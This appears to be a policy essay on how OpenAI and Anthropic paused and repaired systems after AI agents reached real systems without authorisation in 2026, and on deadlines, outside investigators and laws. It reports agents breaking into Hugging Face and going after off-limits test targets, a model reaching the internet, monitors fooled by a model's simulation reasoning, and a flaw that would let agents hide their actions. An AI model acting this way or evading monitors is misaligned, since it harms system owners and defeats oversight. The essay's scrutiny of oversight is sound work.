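| Some training of models meant for release | Stronger security and wider monitoring | After two weeks | 18 August |
| Largest planned training run | Tested safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | 28 August | 1 September |
| Training of the most capable models, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI announced the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Hugging Face was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level. This is some evidence that a company's own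 rule can slow it down, though OpenAI also decided how long the pause should last. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to Astra's release.

The second restart is harder to assess. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 26 August, says the largest run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the run restarted two days later, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The work on those requirements may have been almost finished on the 26th. But OpenAI had not said how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the condition or relaxed it.

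OpenAI did publish one useful result, from a test it built using the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, with tempting off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This measures whether models behave better, which matters more than whether OpenAI has finished a task. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the comparison did not include the internal model that did most of the damage in July.

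In September another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's August report had described several restrictions on internet access as already in force, so either they had gaps or they didn't apply to that model's work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

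According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), before resuming training OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. That is a better condition for restarting than a fixed date, because it depends on whether the repair works. But OpenAI chose the test and decided when its systems had passed. It also waited 22 days to tell the public that training had resumed. A regulator that had ordered the pause could have insisted on approving the restart.

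### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what the company had changed.

| Work | Status on 31 August | What Anthropic was waiting for |
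|---|---|---|
| Its own cyber evaluations | Running again | – |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Running again, under new practices | – |
| Most reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards | Running again | – |
| Some high-risk training environments | Paused | A manual review of each one |
| Other high-risk training environments | Paused | An updated monitor, due "soon" |
| Controls to stop staff running poorly protected agents by accident | Being built | Not stated |

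Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave no completion dates. But it was clearer about what remained on hold and what would end the hold, so readers can later check specific points, such as whether the updated monitor is in place.

Anthropic had begun a larger repair programme in the spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and fixed those before bringing them back. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This rule is a clever substitute for a deadline, because managers who want their engineers back have a reason to finish the repairs. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had published the criteria and named the work that took longest.

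Anthropic also admitted that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about a training environment as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company said it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning but did not say when it would finish.

In a later assessment, Anthropic tested its new monitors on the summer's incidents. The monitors that watch a model live and can block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. Some newer monitors that review the record afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. Few of the organisations discussed so far have checked a repair against the accident that prompted it, and fewer have published a bad result.

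The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found the missing records while gathering material for METR to investigate, so preparing for an outside investigation improved the company's own investigation before METR's began.

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter to Anthropic about the incidents, and the company answered two weeks later. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked it to publish a report as thorough as OpenAI's, adding "By what date?", and gave the company until 15 September to reply in full. Anthropic's later assessment contains much of the analysis he wanted. But one member of Congress can't compel a company to answer or to finish a repair. A committee can subpoena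 documents and testimony, but a subpoena wouldn't set a date for the work.

### Do outside reviewers get dated replies?

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, its planned repairs were out of scope, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. METR's report was the main independent account of the incident, but it doesn't assess whether OpenAI's 34 measures were the right ones or how long they should take.

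OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR was free to say whether it thought anything important was missing, and it reported that nothing was, except in the cases noted in the text. OpenAI responded well when the researchers pointed out limitations in the data. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

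METR also wrote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry influenced its drafting and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. It shows the main weakness of an investigation by invitation, which is that an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

That same summer, METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in its monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while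 the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, which protect products in public use. They had not verified this. The wording leaves open whether OpenAI had fixed any flaws that affected only its internal research, where the summer's trouble began.

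Outsiders have also reviewed what companies write about their own risks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as a good example of an outsider checking whether a company has enough evidence for its claims. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. None of these companies seems to have been required to answer each of the reviewer's criticisms publicly by a set date.

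Anthropic's latest Risk Report shows why such answers would be useful. The company published the 186-page report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It disclosed that some filters introduced in May 2025 to block help with making biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but the gap lasted 11 months, and the public heard about it four months after it closed. An outside reviewer with a list of safeguards to verify might have found it sooner.

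### What the law puts a date on

New AI laws do set deadlines, but nearly all of them are for telling somebody that something went wrong.

| Instrument | What has a date | Does it date a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Replies to the European Commission's requests for information | It can, if the Commission requires one |
| EU Code of Practice | First incident report in 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks | No |
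| California's SB 53 | Incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident report in 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | Audits, from 2028 | Not by itself |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. If its evaluation of a model raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk or take the model off the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the powers in the table, only this one resembles the American nuclear regulator's orders after Fukushima.

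The Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer first and then make the developer's proposals legally binding. This could work well for repairs because the developer, which knows how long the work should take, would propose the date but could not later change it on its own.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. This limits the Commission's power over incidents like the one in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. The Commission might still have been able to act because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. There is no clear sign that it has yet used the new power to set a date for a repair.

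The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, they must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, its shortest limit, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, so a slower repair postpones that deadline.

These limits wouldn't have changed much in July, because both companies disclosed quickly once they knew. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on the 20th, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on the 21st. Anthropic went public a week after it began searching its records. The longer delays came before the companies knew. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for months, and a reporting deadline doesn't start until the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents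 won't miss the deadline.

California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. Another provision, which could matter more for repairs, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If OpenAI had written a completion date for its shutdown tool into that framework, missing it might have been a violation. But this also gives companies a good reason to keep such dates out of their frameworks and put them in blog posts or a non-binding roadmap, if they publish them at all.

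An audit deadline, like the one in Illinois, is a step closer to a repair deadline. Auditors can find a safeguard missing one year and still missing the next. The developer can be made to add it between audits only if somebody has the power to act on the first one.

### Voluntary auditors and evaluators

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The auditor or board committee might ask for a repair's completion date, but the accord does not appear to require one. The companies could still make good use of it by giving the auditor a list of every unfinished repair with its original due date and asking for an annual report on the overdue ones.

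The companies have made a more ambitious promise about embedded evaluators. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports, citing CNBC, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. An evaluator with that much access could ask an engineer to show her whether the shutdown tool worked, without waiting for an announcement.

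How useful this is to anyone else will depend on the terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its incidents lets employees share confidential information and lets METR look at records from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but the company could still end the investigation at an awkward moment by refusing an extension. Anthropic's roadmap promises a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December, which should show whether the company wants to give up some of that control.

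### What a duty to reply would add

American transport officials have 90 days to answer an accident investigator's recommendations. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have owed METR and Redwood a written answer to each finding by 9 November if they had delivered their 61 pages on 11 August, the last day of the summer's embedded review. For each vulnerability, OpenAI would have had to confirm that it had fixed the problem, give a date by which it would, or explain why it would not.

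OpenAI would have met part of that duty 18 days early, because by 22 October it had told the reviewers that the production flaws were fixed. The rule would also have required OpenAI to respond about the rest, and allowed the reviewers to say publicly that a response was missing or inadequate.

This would be a modest reform, since an organisation can keep replying for years without acting, as the Federal Aviation Administration did on cockpit traffic displays. But it would suit AI developers better than it suits some regulators. A developer doesn't have to consult the public or wait for Congress before it patches its own software, so it has fewer excuses for a reply without a date. Ninety days is probably too long for a flaw that agents could exploit immediately. Even the 30 days that the Department of Transportation now gives its agencies for urgent recommendations looks slow for AI.

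The rule works only if somebody makes recommendations, and at present an AI developer can avoid awkward ones by not asking for any. The scope of METR's work at OpenAI excluded the repairs.

### The case for an independent investigator

METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised the limits on the researchers' access and called for access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, through legislation if necessary.

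A public investigator with legal powers would choose its own scope, so it could examine the repairs as well as the incident. It would not depend on the company's goodwill. It could also follow up for years, after the press had lost interest and an eight-week agreement had expired.

An investigator would also see incidents at more than one company, and could warn all of them about a hazard at once and ask each for a dated reply. If each company learns about a hazard only when a competitor chooses to publish, the same accident may happen several times. Anthropic began looking through its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found similar problems. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

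Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. In OpenAI's pilot, the researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. A public list of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. But aviation investigators handle trade secrets too, and American law stops the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings. An AI investigator could publish the status of a repair without its technical details, such as "Recommendation 7, high severity, accepted, due 30 September, not yet verified". That entry would not help anyone break into a system, but it would let the public see if the deadline had passed without a verified repair.

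Speed is a more difficult objection. The NTSB took almost exactly a year to finish its report on the Washington collision. A year after July 2026, the models involved may be obsolete and their developers may have rebuilt the systems around them twice. OpenAI's own report took 36 days. An AI investigator would have to work more like METR did, issuing urgent recommendations first and an initial report within weeks, and accept that it would sometimes be wrong. It could still spend a year on the deeper causes, because a company's habits change more slowly than its models.

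A government agency would also struggle to find qualified staff. Three specialists had to delegate much of their reading of more than 1,000 very long records to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. An agency would need a similar budget of its own, and staff who could earn far more at the companies they were investigating. It would probably have to borrow experts from METR, universities and competing developers, which would bring back some of the conflicts of interest it was meant to avoid. The NTSB has long managed a similar problem by letting manufacturers contribute technical staff while its own investigators stay in charge.

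Companies might also become less open. OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing details this summer that no law clearly required, and their lawyers might advise against doing so again if an investigator's findings could lead to fines. European aviation law reduces this problem by keeping safety recommendations separate from blame, and an AI law could do the same. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, since a frank report would help anyone suing them. But losing some openness seems better than letting each developer decide whether its own accident deserves an investigation.

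Like accident investigators elsewhere, the new body shouldn't set completion dates. It could judge the date a company offers, report if the company misses it, and refer a dangerous delay to a regulator. In Europe that regulator could be the Commission. In the United States, Congress would have to choose one and give it the power to order the repair.
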